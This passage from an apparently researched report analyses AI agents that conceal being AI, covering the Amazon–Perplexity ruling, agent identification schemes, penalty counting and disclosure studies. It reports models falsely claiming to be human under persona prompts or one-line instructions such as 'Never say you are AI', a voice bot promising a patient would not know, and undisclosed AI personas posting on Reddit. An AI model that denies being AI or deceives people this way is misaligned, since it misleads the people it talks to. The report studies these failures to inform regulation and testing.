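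The disguise took no special effort. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security, explains that a browser that makes purchases for someone has to make them as that person. The Assistant works inside the customer's own logged-in session, so Amazon sees a customer shopping unless the Assistant identifies itself.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent. A CFAA claim requires proof that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising.

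On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company kept using Facebook after Facebook had ordered it to stop. Amazon had not authorized the Assistant's access, even if customers had let it into their accounts. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems or creating accounts for them, and required it to destroy the data the agents had collected. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

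On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the court held that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Either the customer or Perplexity must therefore have accessed Amazon's computers.

The court looked at how the messages travelled to decide whether Perplexity or its customer had accessed Amazon's site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Assistant sends screenshots of the customer's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for moving around the site. The customer's computer then communicates with Amazon. Because Perplexity's servers never do so directly, the court concluded that the customer had accessed the site.

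Amazon argued, according to the law firm ZwillGen, that Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. Someone who gives a burglar step-by-step directions is not innocent, but the comparison fails here because these customers were entitled to use their own accounts. The court also applied the rule that judges should read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory might have made it a crime for ordinary people to shop with an AI browser.

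California's law defines access more broadly, but the court held that this law also concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

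**What remains undecided.** The ruling concerned a preliminary order, so the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims, and sent the case back. It said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions. Courts may rule differently on other agents. Many run in the cloud, where the developer's own servers contact the website. Cooley notes that this design, or closer control by the developer, could support a finding that the developer accessed the site.

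McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the result as better law than the order it replaced. Eric Goldman, a law professor who runs the blog, warns in comments on the same post that courts will now have to examine how much a supplier helps its users, and that at some undefined point the supplier will legally become the one acting. He compares this to a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against the maker of software that brokers used to snap up tickets.

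The ruling also shifts risk towards customers. In a footnote, the court said that Amazon could still regulate access through its contracts with users. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's terms on agents are addressed to users who deploy them, not to companies like Perplexity. A shopper could therefore be in breach when the Assistant fails to identify itself, even if they never thought about its user-agent string.

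Disguising an agent from a website is not in itself hacking, at least if the agent works through its user's own browser and account. The website can ban such agents in its terms, but to enforce the ban it must identify the customers who use them and then take action against people whose business it wants. Most websites will probably prefer technical barriers, which are a further reason to make agents look human.

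The court hardly needed to consider the disguise, let alone approve it, because the question of who had accessed the computers came first. The digital-rights group EFF, whose explanation of the technology the court adopted, notes that difficult questions about an AI's "intent" were irrelevant for the same reason. The disguise would be central to a claim of fraud or deceptive practices, or to a claim under a bot-disclosure law if the agent had fooled a person rather than a server.

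If other courts adopt this reasoning, treating the agent as a tool will strengthen claims against users and weaken claims against developers. The hatchback's owner, for example, would be treated as having told the buyer "I'm around after ten". A developer that runs its own agent is also the user, so it gains nothing from the distinction. Anthropic was in this position when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police.

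The case is harder when the agent does something the user did not intend. Suppose a customer asks for socks and the agent, while looking for a discount, enters a part of the site closed to customers. The customer did not intend that access, and under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning the developer may not have accessed anything. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee in the autumn of 2026 that hacking laws are poorly suited to such agents.

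### Making agents traceable

Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, tie them to their owners, make operators liable and require platforms to enforce all this. Engineers are working on the technical half. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. One session dealt with delegation and traceability. Flanagan says that most of the problems are decades old and that AI makes them faster and larger. She also asks what identifying an agent reveals about the person it acts for. Exposing that person's information is the main drawback of every proposal that follows.

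A user-agent string is a weak identifier because any program can put any text in it. A cryptographic signature is stronger. The company behind an agent publishes one of a pair of keys and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published one, so an impostor without the secret key cannot pass for that company's agent.

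How much an identifier reduces users' privacy depends on whether they share it. If every Comet user's agent carried the same signature, Amazon would learn only that a customer was using Comet. If each agent had its own, websites could compare records and follow one person's agent from a pharmacy to a political forum. A shared signature protects users' privacy but leads an investigator only to the company behind Comet, which might not know which customer was responsible.

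A dishonest operator would leave the signature off, and its agent would look like a person using a browser. Honest companies may do the same if websites use identifiers mainly to shut agents out. Perplexity was well known and easy to trace, yet it refused to send a line of text that would have identified its agent and got it blocked. Operators are more likely to identify their agents if they get something in return, such as access that anonymous agents cannot have.

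Registration would link each agent's identifier to a person or company that had proved its identity, much as a number plate is linked to a car's registered keeper. The public would see only the identifier, and the registrar would release the name to a court or the police. If GitHub had required this of automated accounts, Shambaugh could have asked a court for the name of Rathbun's operator instead of waiting for the operator to write to him.

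The register would be sensitive because it would connect people to whatever their agents did, including research on an illness or work for an unpopular cause. A leak or a hostile government could expose all of them at once. Registration would also burden hobbyists, who start and delete agents casually.

Fraudsters would register through shell companies, pay somebody else to sign up, or use a stolen identity, which would point investigators at an innocent person. A register also depends on the quality of its checks, and Lingo's were too weak to stop the false caller ID on the New Hampshire robocall. Operators in other countries or using their own machines could avoid registering altogether. Registration would help against them only if services recognised and refused unregistered agents.

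With **verified delegation**, the user signs a digital statement of what the agent may do, for whom and until when. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) describes a version that builds on the systems people already use to let one app access another. The agent shows the statement to anyone it deals with, and they can verify it before relying on anything the agent promises.

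A restaurant could then require a bot to show whom it was booking for, which would make the European Commission's expectation that agents name their principals enforceable in practice. At Davos, the organiser would have known that the agent had no authority to buy a sponsorship if it had seen a statement allowing meetings but no spending.

A statement identifying the person behind an agent may tell strangers more than they need to know. A plumber doesn't need a customer's full name to give a quote, and a restaurant may only want to know that someone will pay if the customer doesn't show up. Cryptography can prove that an identified person is responsible for the agent while keeping their name hidden unless there is a dispute, although someone still has to hold the name.

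The reseller could respond by recruiting friends as principals and booking one table for each. Proof of delegation also shows only that an agent is authorized to act, not that it is honest. The owner of the hatchback could give her agent a valid statement that it may sell the car, and the agent could show the statement to the buyer just before lying about the crash.

Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, in *Personhood Credentials* (2024), propose verifying humans rather than AI agents. An issuer, such as a government, grants a credential after checking that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one from that issuer. The holder can prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. Each person has one pseudonym per website, different at each site, so a site can stop someone from opening many accounts, but two sites can't compare pseudonyms to find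 out that they share a user.

These credentials would be most useful against the campaign of 200,000 posts from imaginary citizens, because each persona on a site that required them would need a real person behind it. They would not have identified Rathbun's operator, because they are deliberately designed to hide who the holder is. They can limit how many false people one operator creates, but they cannot lead a victim to the operator.

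The design protects holders better than a register does, but the issuer must still collect passports, fingerprints or something similar first. People who lack documents or distrust the issuer could lose access to much of the internet if websites began to demand credentials for everything. Anyone who controlled the issuer could also shut out critics.

Some holders would sell or lend their credentials, and an agent using one would pass as human, because a credential proves only that a person obtained it. A site can limit each credential to one account and ban it after abuse, so an operator who wanted ten thousand personas would have to recruit about ten thousand people. But an operator who needed only one persona, such as a nurse looking for a flat, could use his own credential.

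## Counting violations and setting penalties when deception is automated

Once investigators have traced an agent to a liable company, a court has to decide how much the company owes. American bot laws usually set a maximum penalty per violation but don't define a violation, so the penalty for an agent's deception can vary ten-thousandfold depending on what the court counts as one.

### What counts as one violation

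Suppose a company that fits kitchens has an agent send 10,000 sales messages without disclosing that it is a bot. The agent writes five times to each of 2,000 people, from 20 accounts, over ten days. Assume this breaks a law with a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Counsel Stack's *California § 17206* lists that maximum for the section government lawyers would use to seek penalties for a breach of the BOT Act.

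| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each message | 10,000 | $25 million |
| Each person contacted | 2,000 | $5 million |
| Each account | 20 | $50,000 |
| Each day | 10 | $25,000 |
| The whole campaign | 1 | $2,500 |

California's courts have often counted violations by the number of people misled. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, the state's Supreme Court held that sellers who told one person several lies had committed one violation, not several. On that count, the kitchen company would face up to $5 million.

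But courts can choose another unit for counting violations when the facts call for it. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, an appeals court accepted a count of individual communications and upheld penalties of about $302 million, at $1,250 per violation. It removed the penalties for sales conversations because nobody had proved what the salespeople said. A company could seldom use that argument if it had logs of every word its AI agent said.

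Some statutes specify how to count violations. Under another California section published by Counsel Stack, anyone who intentionally violates an injunction against false advertising owes up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of continuing conduct is a separate violation. A daily count suits a misleading billboard, but if it were applied to an agent, the penalty for a day with a million messages could be no higher than for a day with ten.

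New Jersey's rising scale produces the most extreme result. If each of 10,000 messages were a separate offence, the first would cost $2,500, the second $5,000 and the rest $10,000 each, for a total of $99,987,500. A court would more likely read "second offence" as one committed after a finding on the first. All 10,000 messages would then be first offences, for a total of $25 million.

The total in private claims also depends on how violations are counted. California's companion-chatbot law lets users claim $1,000 per violation (Baker Botts, 2026). That law would not cover a kitchen sale, but if a bot-disclosure law offered the same sum, the company would owe $2 million if violations were counted per person and $10 million if they were counted per message. Both totals assume that every recipient sues or joins a class action.

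A capped fine avoids the need to count violations. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, a small company with a turnover of €4 million faces a maximum fine of €120,000, whether its agent sent ten messages or ten million.

### What a court may cut and a defendant can pay

These totals are maximums. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536*, which covers false advertising, requires California courts to impose a penalty for each violation but to weigh the relevant circumstances when setting the amount. These include how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and the defendant's assets. The section sets no minimum, so a judge who counted all 10,000 messages as violations could impose a penalty of one dollar for each.

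The Constitution also limits how large penalties can be. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and a large award of fixed damages to private plaintiffs can violate due process. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury found that a marketing company had made 1,850,440 unlawful robocalls, which at $500 each came to about $925 million. The Ninth Circuit accepted that an award of that size might be unconstitutional even though $500 for one call was not, and sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether it was.

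The amount a regulator can collect also depends on what the defendant can pay. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* describes a $500,000 penalty against the toy maker Apitor that the agency suspended in full because the company could not pay. The agency also suspended part of a $25 million judgment against Ascend Ecom, which had sold people supposedly AI-powered online shops. Amazon, by contrast, agreed to a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds over its Prime subscriptions. Regulators can collect large penalties from large companies, but anyone with a rented server can run a deceptive agent, including people who could not pay such a penalty.

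### Comparing the penalty with the gain

A business that weighs costs against benefits will compare its gain from a deception with the penalty it can expect. The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968. In its simplest form:

expected penalty = chance that the authorities catch the offender and win × sum they collect

Suppose that hiding the bot earns the kitchen company $20,000 more in profit than an honest agent would have. If a court counts messages and the company can pay $25 million, a 0.08% chance of being penalized, or 1 in 1,250, is enough to cancel the gain. The chance must be 0.4% if the court counts people, 40% if it counts accounts, and 80% if it counts days. If the court counts a single violation, the company comes out ahead even if it is certain to lose the case.

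If the company owns only $100,000, the chance of a penalty must be 20% to deter it, because the court can collect no more than $100,000 whether it counts messages or people. When both counts produce penalties larger than a defendant can pay, the choice between them doesn't affect deterrence.

A per-message penalty grows as fast as the gain, so a company that can pay it never improves the ratio of gain to penalty by sending more messages. With a capped fine, the gain can keep growing after the penalty reaches its limit. If hiding the bot earned €2 per message, a small company that sent 100,000 messages would gain €200,000 and face a fine of at most €120,000, so it would profit even if it were certain to be fined. A regulator would have to rely on its power to order the product off the market.

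The formula assumes that a person chose to deceive. When the agent lies without being told to, the deployer should compare the expected penalty with the cost of preventing the lie. If the kitchen company's agent is supposed to identify itself but denies being a bot in 1% of its messages, there would be 100 violations under a law without a mental element, and the maximum penalty would be $250,000. If the chance of enforcement were 1%, the expected penalty would be $2,500, which might pay for a few days of testing.

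### The fake comments on net neutrality

The best precedent for deception on this scale is the flood of fake public comments sent to the FCC in 2017, which involved millions of stolen identities and very little AI. The FCC had proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing traffic, and it received more than 22 million comments. New York's Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*.

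A group of broadband companies spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of the fakes. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with rewards such as gift cards, but nearly all the firms made up the responses. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* reports that one firm, which it identifies as LCX, copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from a stolen database. The firm took most of the rest from comments it had supplied for an earlier FCC proceeding.

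Six firms settled, three in 2021 and three in 2023. The table's comment counts and 2023 payments come from Insurance Journal (2023), and its 2021 payments come from Law & Crime.

| Firm | Fake comments to the FCC | Paid | Per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 4.8 million | $3.7 million | 77 cents |
| Opt-Intelligence | More than 250,000 | $550,000 | Less than $2.20 |
| React2Media | 329,000 | $150,000 | 46 cents |
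| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 | 33 cents |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 | 2 cents |
| Ifficient | More than 840,000 | $85,000 | 10 cents |

Some comments appear twice because Ifficient passed on responses from firms it had hired. The total of about $5 million works out to 59 cents for each of the 8.5 million people impersonated. Even that overstates the penalty per identity, since several of the firms had also faked comments, letters or petitions in other campaigns. A penalty of $2,500 per identity would have come to more than $21 billion.

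The companies that funded the campaign paid no penalties. The Attorney General did not find that they had broken New York law, having found no evidence that they or their lobbying firm had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, although the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. A business that gives an AI agent a target and never reads its output might also avoid penalties under any law that requires knowledge.

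The inquiry was also slow. It was already six months old in November 2017 (Pullen, 2017), a month before the FCC repealed the rules. The first settlements came about four years after the inquiry began, and the second group came after about six.

Investigators had clues that an agent might not leave. The Attorney General set up a website where people could search the comments for their names, which worked because the names belonged to real people. Most of the other fake comments used invented names. The Attorney General's report traced 7.7 million of those, in favour of net neutrality, to a 19-year-old student using software, and none of the six settlements covers them. Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, argue that the authorities detected the scheme because it was relatively crude, and that AI can now produce convincing comments in bulk. If an agent invented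 the commenters and gave each one a different style and argument, no real person would find their name misused, and investigators would have no repeated text to search for.

### Devumi's fake followers

Devumi, whose fake accounts helped inspire the BOT Act, charged up to $3,997 for 500,000 Twitter followers, or less than a cent each, according to Engadget's *New York settles with company selling fake social media followers* (2019). It made more than 250,000 sales of followers and other social media activity. The Hill's *Company that sold fake social media followers settles with NY state* puts its revenue at about $15 million between 2015 and 2017.

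The New York Times exposed Devumi's business in January 2018. New York settled a year later for $50,000, which covered the cost of its investigation, and Florida settled for the same amount. In October 2019 the FTC settled its first complaint about fake measures of social media influence. According to Paul, Weiss' *Social Media Bot Company Devumi LLC Reaches $2.5 Million Settlement with FTC* (2019), the $2.5 million judgment was against the company's owner, German Calas, and the FTC would suspend the rest once he had paid $250,000. Constantine Cannon (2019) attributes the suspension to his inability to pay.

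The three authorities were therefore due $350,000, about 2.3% of Devumi's revenue. That is 10 cents for each of its roughly 3.5 million automated accounts, some of which copied real users' photographs and personal details. Even if Calas had known from the start that he would be caught, the business would still have made money at any profit margin above 2.3%, leaving aside his legal fees and the ban on doing it again.

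In its complaint against Devumi, the FTC counted more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers. A penalty of $2,500 per order would have come to at least $145 million, but the FTC could not seek such a penalty for a first breach of section 5 of the FTC Act. A rule in force since October 2024 bans the sale of fake followers and allows civil penalties for knowing violations. A similar seller could now face a much larger judgment, though the FTC could still collect it only if the seller had kept the money.

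### How much the authorities can pursue

Both cases concerned American companies that investigators could identify, but most impersonation complaints do not. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) reports that people filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025, over 1 million of them about impostors. Losses to impostors had almost tripled since 2020, to $3.5 billion.

The FBI's count of complaints about fake government officials rose more sharply, from 14,200 in 2023 to 17,300 in 2024 and 32,500 in 2025, according to FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025* (2026). The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put losses at $797.9 million. Victims lost far more, $3 billion, to business email compromise, which includes messages like the one from the fake finance director. The FTC's database includes reports from IC3, so the two agencies' totals overlap.

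Nobody knows how many of these scams used AI agents. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports that the FBI's first count of complaints linked to AI found 22,364, with losses of $893 million. That count also includes scams that used cloned voices and forged documents. It probably misses many cases, because victims who never suspected AI would not mention it.

The FTC brought 40 enforcement actions over fraud and similar practices in its 2025 financial year, compared with 3 million fraud reports, or one action for every 75,000 reports. One action can stop a scheme that produced thousands of complaints, so a scheme's chance of escaping enforcement is a little lower than that ratio implies. But the FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. People who bought a decent product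 from an undisclosed bot would complain even less often.

The FTC's budget request provides for 583 consumer-protection posts, which also have to cover children's privacy, subscriptions, ticket prices and other areas. MLex (2026) reports that 71 of them would work on privacy and identity protection. Congress gave the whole agency $383.6 million for 2026, about 10% less than the year before. Other agencies share the work, but the country still had no government-wide strategy against scams in March 2026, and Bagdoyan (2026) calls for one in *Consumer Protection*, a statement for the US Government Accountability Office.

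Offenders abroad are even harder to punish. FEDagent reports that many of the scams involving fake officials began in overseas call centres. To gather evidence in another country, the FTC may have to hire foreign lawyers and ask a foreign court for help, and some countries don't allow evidence-gathering before a case begins. Many countries also refuse to enforce judgments for civil penalties, so the sum collected there is close to zero regardless of how a court counts the messages.

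The FTC therefore concentrates on companies it can reach, American or foreign, that provide scammers with payment processing or phone lines. For example, the British payment processor Paddle agreed to pay $5 million over its work for alleged tech-support scammers in Cyprus. Freezing the money quickly can achieve more than a penalty years later. In 2024 an FBI team that alerts banks to recent fraud acted on 2,651 incidents and froze $469 million of the $651.5 million victims reported losing. This helps the company whose clerk paid the fake finance director, if the clerk notices in time, but it doesn't address fake comments or followers.

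### Public enforcement, private suits and platform removal

Public enforcers can demand a company's records, and they can act when no customer has lost money. New York's investigators needed such powers to trace the fake comments through several layers of contractors. But public enforcers must choose among cases, and a case about an undisclosed bot that made an otherwise honest sale will rarely seem urgent. The fiscal analysis in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) estimates that a day in court costs about $10,500. At the bill's proposed penalty of $1,000 per violation, the state would need to prove eleven violations to cover one day. It could do so easily if each message counted as a violation, but not if the whole campaign counted as one.

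Private suits don't depend on an agency's priorities, and fixed damages give lawyers a reason to bring them. California's wiretapping law, for example, allows damages of $5,000 per violation. Baker Botts found that suits alleging illegal wiretapping through website chatbots rose from 2 in 2021 to 30 in 2025. Plaintiffs sued the businesses that used the chatbots on their sites, not the suppliers that built them. This suggests that people would use a private right of action in a bot-disclosure law, mostly against deployers that can be located and can pay damages.

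The objection is that lawyers would use it in the wrong cases. A lawyer can earn more by suing a solvent retailer over a badly placed notice than by suing an anonymous fraudster, and the threat of paying $1,000 for every customer could force the retailer to settle over a trivial fault. Federal courts also require a concrete injury, which a customer who is happy with a new kitchen may not have. Capping the total for each campaign would reduce the pressure on honest companies but weaken deterrence for the largest campaigns.

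Unlike prosecutors and private plaintiffs, platforms can act against an account without knowing who runs it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that Meta acted against 1.4 billion accounts in the last quarter of 2024. Courts could not handle anywhere near that many cases. GitHub could have suspended the account that attacked Scott Shambaugh on the day of the attack, while its operator was still unknown.

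When a platform removes an account, however, the operator loses only that account, and an agent can open another. The platform also has to detect the account first. The committee cites a study by Kristina Radivojevic and colleagues, whose test bots, built on models like those behind ChatGPT, created accounts that the platforms neither detected nor removed. Platforms also remove real people's accounts by mistake, and those people may have little chance to appeal. Removal does not compensate victims, and an agent that works by email or telephone may never need a social media account.

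## Checking whether agents disclose and whether disclosure changes what people do

An authority has to catch an agent hiding that it is an AI before it can penalise a company for it. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether dozens of models disclose that they are AI, using methods that a regulator could copy. Other experiments have tested whether people can recognise an AI without a notice, and whether a notice changes their decisions.

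### Whether models admit to being AI

In 2024, WIRED tested a customer-service voice bot from Bland AI in a mock call from a dermatology office. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was AI. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the tester suggested that a patient called Jessica might feel uncomfortable talking to an AI, and the bot replied that she "won't even know she's talking to an AI agent". It withdrew the promise after WIRED told it to think about its ethical standards. The tester's suggestion was enough to override the disclosure instruction, but a single test of one bot can't show how often this happens.

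*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how often six text models disclosed that they were AI when asked. The researchers used 20 versions of the question "are you an AI?" and collected 7,000 answers per model. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. Under a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", most of the models disclosed almost every time. When the prompt said that the model was a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most of them. When it also told the model not to say it was AI "under any circumstance", every model's rate fell below 1.5%. Adding a line that required disclosure still left the rate below 25%.

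The institute's larger benchmark, *RealityTest* (2026), draws its questions from 784 participants in 49 countries. Its researchers showed them conversations in which the other party might be an AI and asked what they would say next to find out. The researchers then put the most direct of these questions to models playing roles such as a bank's customer-service agent. The prompts did not mention disclosure. The estimated disclosure rate ranged from 8% for Mistral Large to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5 among 17 text models, and from 10% to 57% among six speech models. Of all the graded answers, 35% falsely claimed to be human and another 20% were evasive.

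The researchers then added the sentence "Never say you are AI" to the prompts of the best performers, three text models and three speech models. Disclosure rates fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had disclosed nearly 90% of the time without a role, fell below 5%.

If the travel company told its agent Sophie to hide that it was AI, even the best of these models would probably comply. So when a provider relies only on the model to disclose that it is AI, a business that buys the product can turn disclosure off with a one-sentence instruction.

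Professional roles also reduce disclosure. Diep (2025) asked 16 open-weight models about the source and limits of their expertise, but not directly whether they were AI, in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*. The models acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of answers under neutral prompts, but in only 36.2% when the prompt gave them a human career. The rate was 60.1% for a financial advisor and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience. Diep tried only one wording for each profession, so the gap between the two may reflect the details of the prompts more than the professions.

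Diep also tested whether adding an instruction to the neurosurgeon prompt made models disclose more often that they were AI. They disclosed in 22.7% of answers with no extra instruction, 26.2% with a general instruction to prioritise honesty, and 66.6% with "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly". A deployer that wants to comply should therefore include the specific instruction and test it, because its effect varied widely and at least one model disclosed less often with it than without it.

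All these rates apply only when somebody asks. In *RealityTest*, only 31% of participants' replies included a direct question about whether the other party was an AI or a human, even though the researchers had told participants to find out. In other replies, they asked for a video call or asked whether the other party was married, and more than a third of the replies did not probe its identity at all. In Utah, a business often has to disclose only after a clear request, so most of these replies would probably not trigger the duty.

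The European Commission expects an agent to name its principal, but none of the three studies tested whether agents do this. A regulator would have to write that part of the test itself. Riedl and Desai argue that computer science has neglected what agents owe to third parties.

### Whether people can tell without a notice

These failures would matter less if people could easily recognise AI agents. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first results circulated in 2025) tested whether they can, using 284 students and online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI at the same time, usually for about four minutes, and then chose which was human. The study analysed 1,023 games. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when its prompt told it to act like an introverted young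 person who used slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. Personas can therefore make a model more convincing as well as less likely to disclose that it is an AI.

Those interrogators knew that one of the two was a machine. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested people who had no such warning. They placed undisclosed AI agents in three-member teams that worked by text chat, and afterwards asked 786 participants whether each teammate was human or AI. Participants labelled 32% of the AI teammates and 28% of the human ones as AI, a difference small enough to be chance. Software could accurately tell the two apart from the same conversations. People relied on signs such as speed and fluency, which were only weakly related to whether a teammate was AI.

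People did better in other experiments. Participants in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) told AI from humans with 72% accuracy. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), which removed the time limit, only one participant mistook the AI for the human, although the AI was the older GPT-4.

People may still be able to tell that a voice or video agent is AI. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged each speech system to be human well under half the time. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), 80.5% of people who had talked to a video avatar said they recognised it as AI within ten seconds. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers asked participants how long it took them to realise they were talking to an AI, which revealed that it was one.

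Experience with AI might help people recognise it, but the evidence is mixed. The most experienced listeners in the speech test were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least experienced. But in the text experiments, Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from using chatbots often, and Yan and colleagues found no reliable link between knowing about AI and recognising it. A company whose agent writes to strangers would therefore struggle to argue that it needs no notice because readers can tell they are dealing with AI.

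Researchers at the University of Zurich tested undisclosed AI agents on people who had not agreed to take part. The agents posted on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users share an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder reports that over about four months the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their view. That is about one delta for every 13 comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the invented personas, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to Dataconomy, nobody in the forum flagged the accounts during the experiment.

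The researchers argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted by Retraction Watch, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit suspended the accounts. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that Reddit also made formal legal demands.

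Most of the laws in the previous sections would not have covered this deception. The accounts did not impersonate real people, and California's BOT Act would not have applied because they were not trying to sell anything or influence a vote. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI, but its moderators could not enforce them until they learned of the experiment. The researchers had no comparison group of accounts that disclosed they were AI, so nobody knows how many of the 137 users would have changed their minds if they had known.

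### What a notice changes

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial-services company received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human, assigned at random. A chatbot that did not say it was a bot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by almost 80%. Customers were curt with the disclosed bot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though its abilities were the same.

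A loss of that size gives companies a strong reason to hide their bots. Suppose the kitchen company would make ten sales with an undisclosed agent, at a profit of $2,500 each. If a notice cut sales by 80%, it would make two and lose $20,000 in profit. A competitor that hid its bot could spend that $20,000 on lower prices or more advertising, which puts pressure on honest companies to hide theirs too. The disclosure duty therefore needs the most enforcement in markets where a notice changes the most decisions.

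The same finding could help a prosecutor. If a company denies that its agent is a machine and then argues that the lie was not material, a large fall in sales after disclosure would be good evidence that customers cared.

The experiment predates today's language models and involved one company, so the effect may now be smaller. Luo and colleagues found that customers with experience of AI reacted less strongly. Identifying the bot later in the call also reduced the effect, but Article 50 does not allow companies to delay disclosure.

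Notices do not seem to weaken political arguments in the same way. In a survey experiment reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the effect did not differ significantly between the groups. The word "expert" may have made the AI label more reassuring than an ordinary bot notice would be.

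The two results are compatible because a customer who learns that a caller is a bot can hang up before hearing the offer, while a survey participant reads the argument however it is labeled. Labels might still help against the campaign of 200,000 posts that Desai and Riedl imagine. Each post might remain as persuasive as before, but readers would no longer think that thousands of people had written them. The survey experiment did not test this, because each participant judged a message, not how many people seemed to be behind it.

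A notice may not reduce trust much either. Diep cites a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which warning people that a conversational agent might be inaccurate did not reduce their trust in it when it spoke with authority. However, the warning was about errors, not about whether the speaker was human.

People may also stop noticing labels they see all the time. Gausen and colleagues warn of this habituation and note that Claude and Character.AI identified themselves in small print in January 2026. They did not test how users responded, and the research they cite includes a study of browser security warnings. Luo's customers and the survey participants reacted to a single notice, so those experiments cannot show whether people would still react after seeing many.

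### How a regulator could test an agent

A regulator can check an opening notice by starting a conversation and reading the first message. Checking whether the agent answers truthfully takes more work because the agent generates a new answer each time.

The regulator should test the product that customers use, with the deployer's instructions in place. Diep's models would have passed a test with neutral prompts but failed one that told them to act as neurosurgeons. Testers should use ordinary accounts so that the company cannot easily treat them differently from customers. If the regulator is investigating the provider, it should repeat the test with an added instruction to hide that the agent is AI. This would show how easily a deployer could switch disclosure off.

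The script needs questions with many different wordings. In *RealityTest*, wording explained 26% of the variation in text models' answers, and the choice of model explained 18%. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the best performer, disclosed only about 40% of the time when asked the least effective questions. The California Assembly committee suggests developers could generate test prompts cheaply with software, but *RealityTest* found machine-written questions much less varied than human ones. A regulator could start with the benchmark's 573 direct text questions, which are public, and add half-joking ones like the TaskRabbit worker's. It should ask some of them late in a conversation, because 20 earlier exchanges raised disclosure in some scenarios and lowered it in others.

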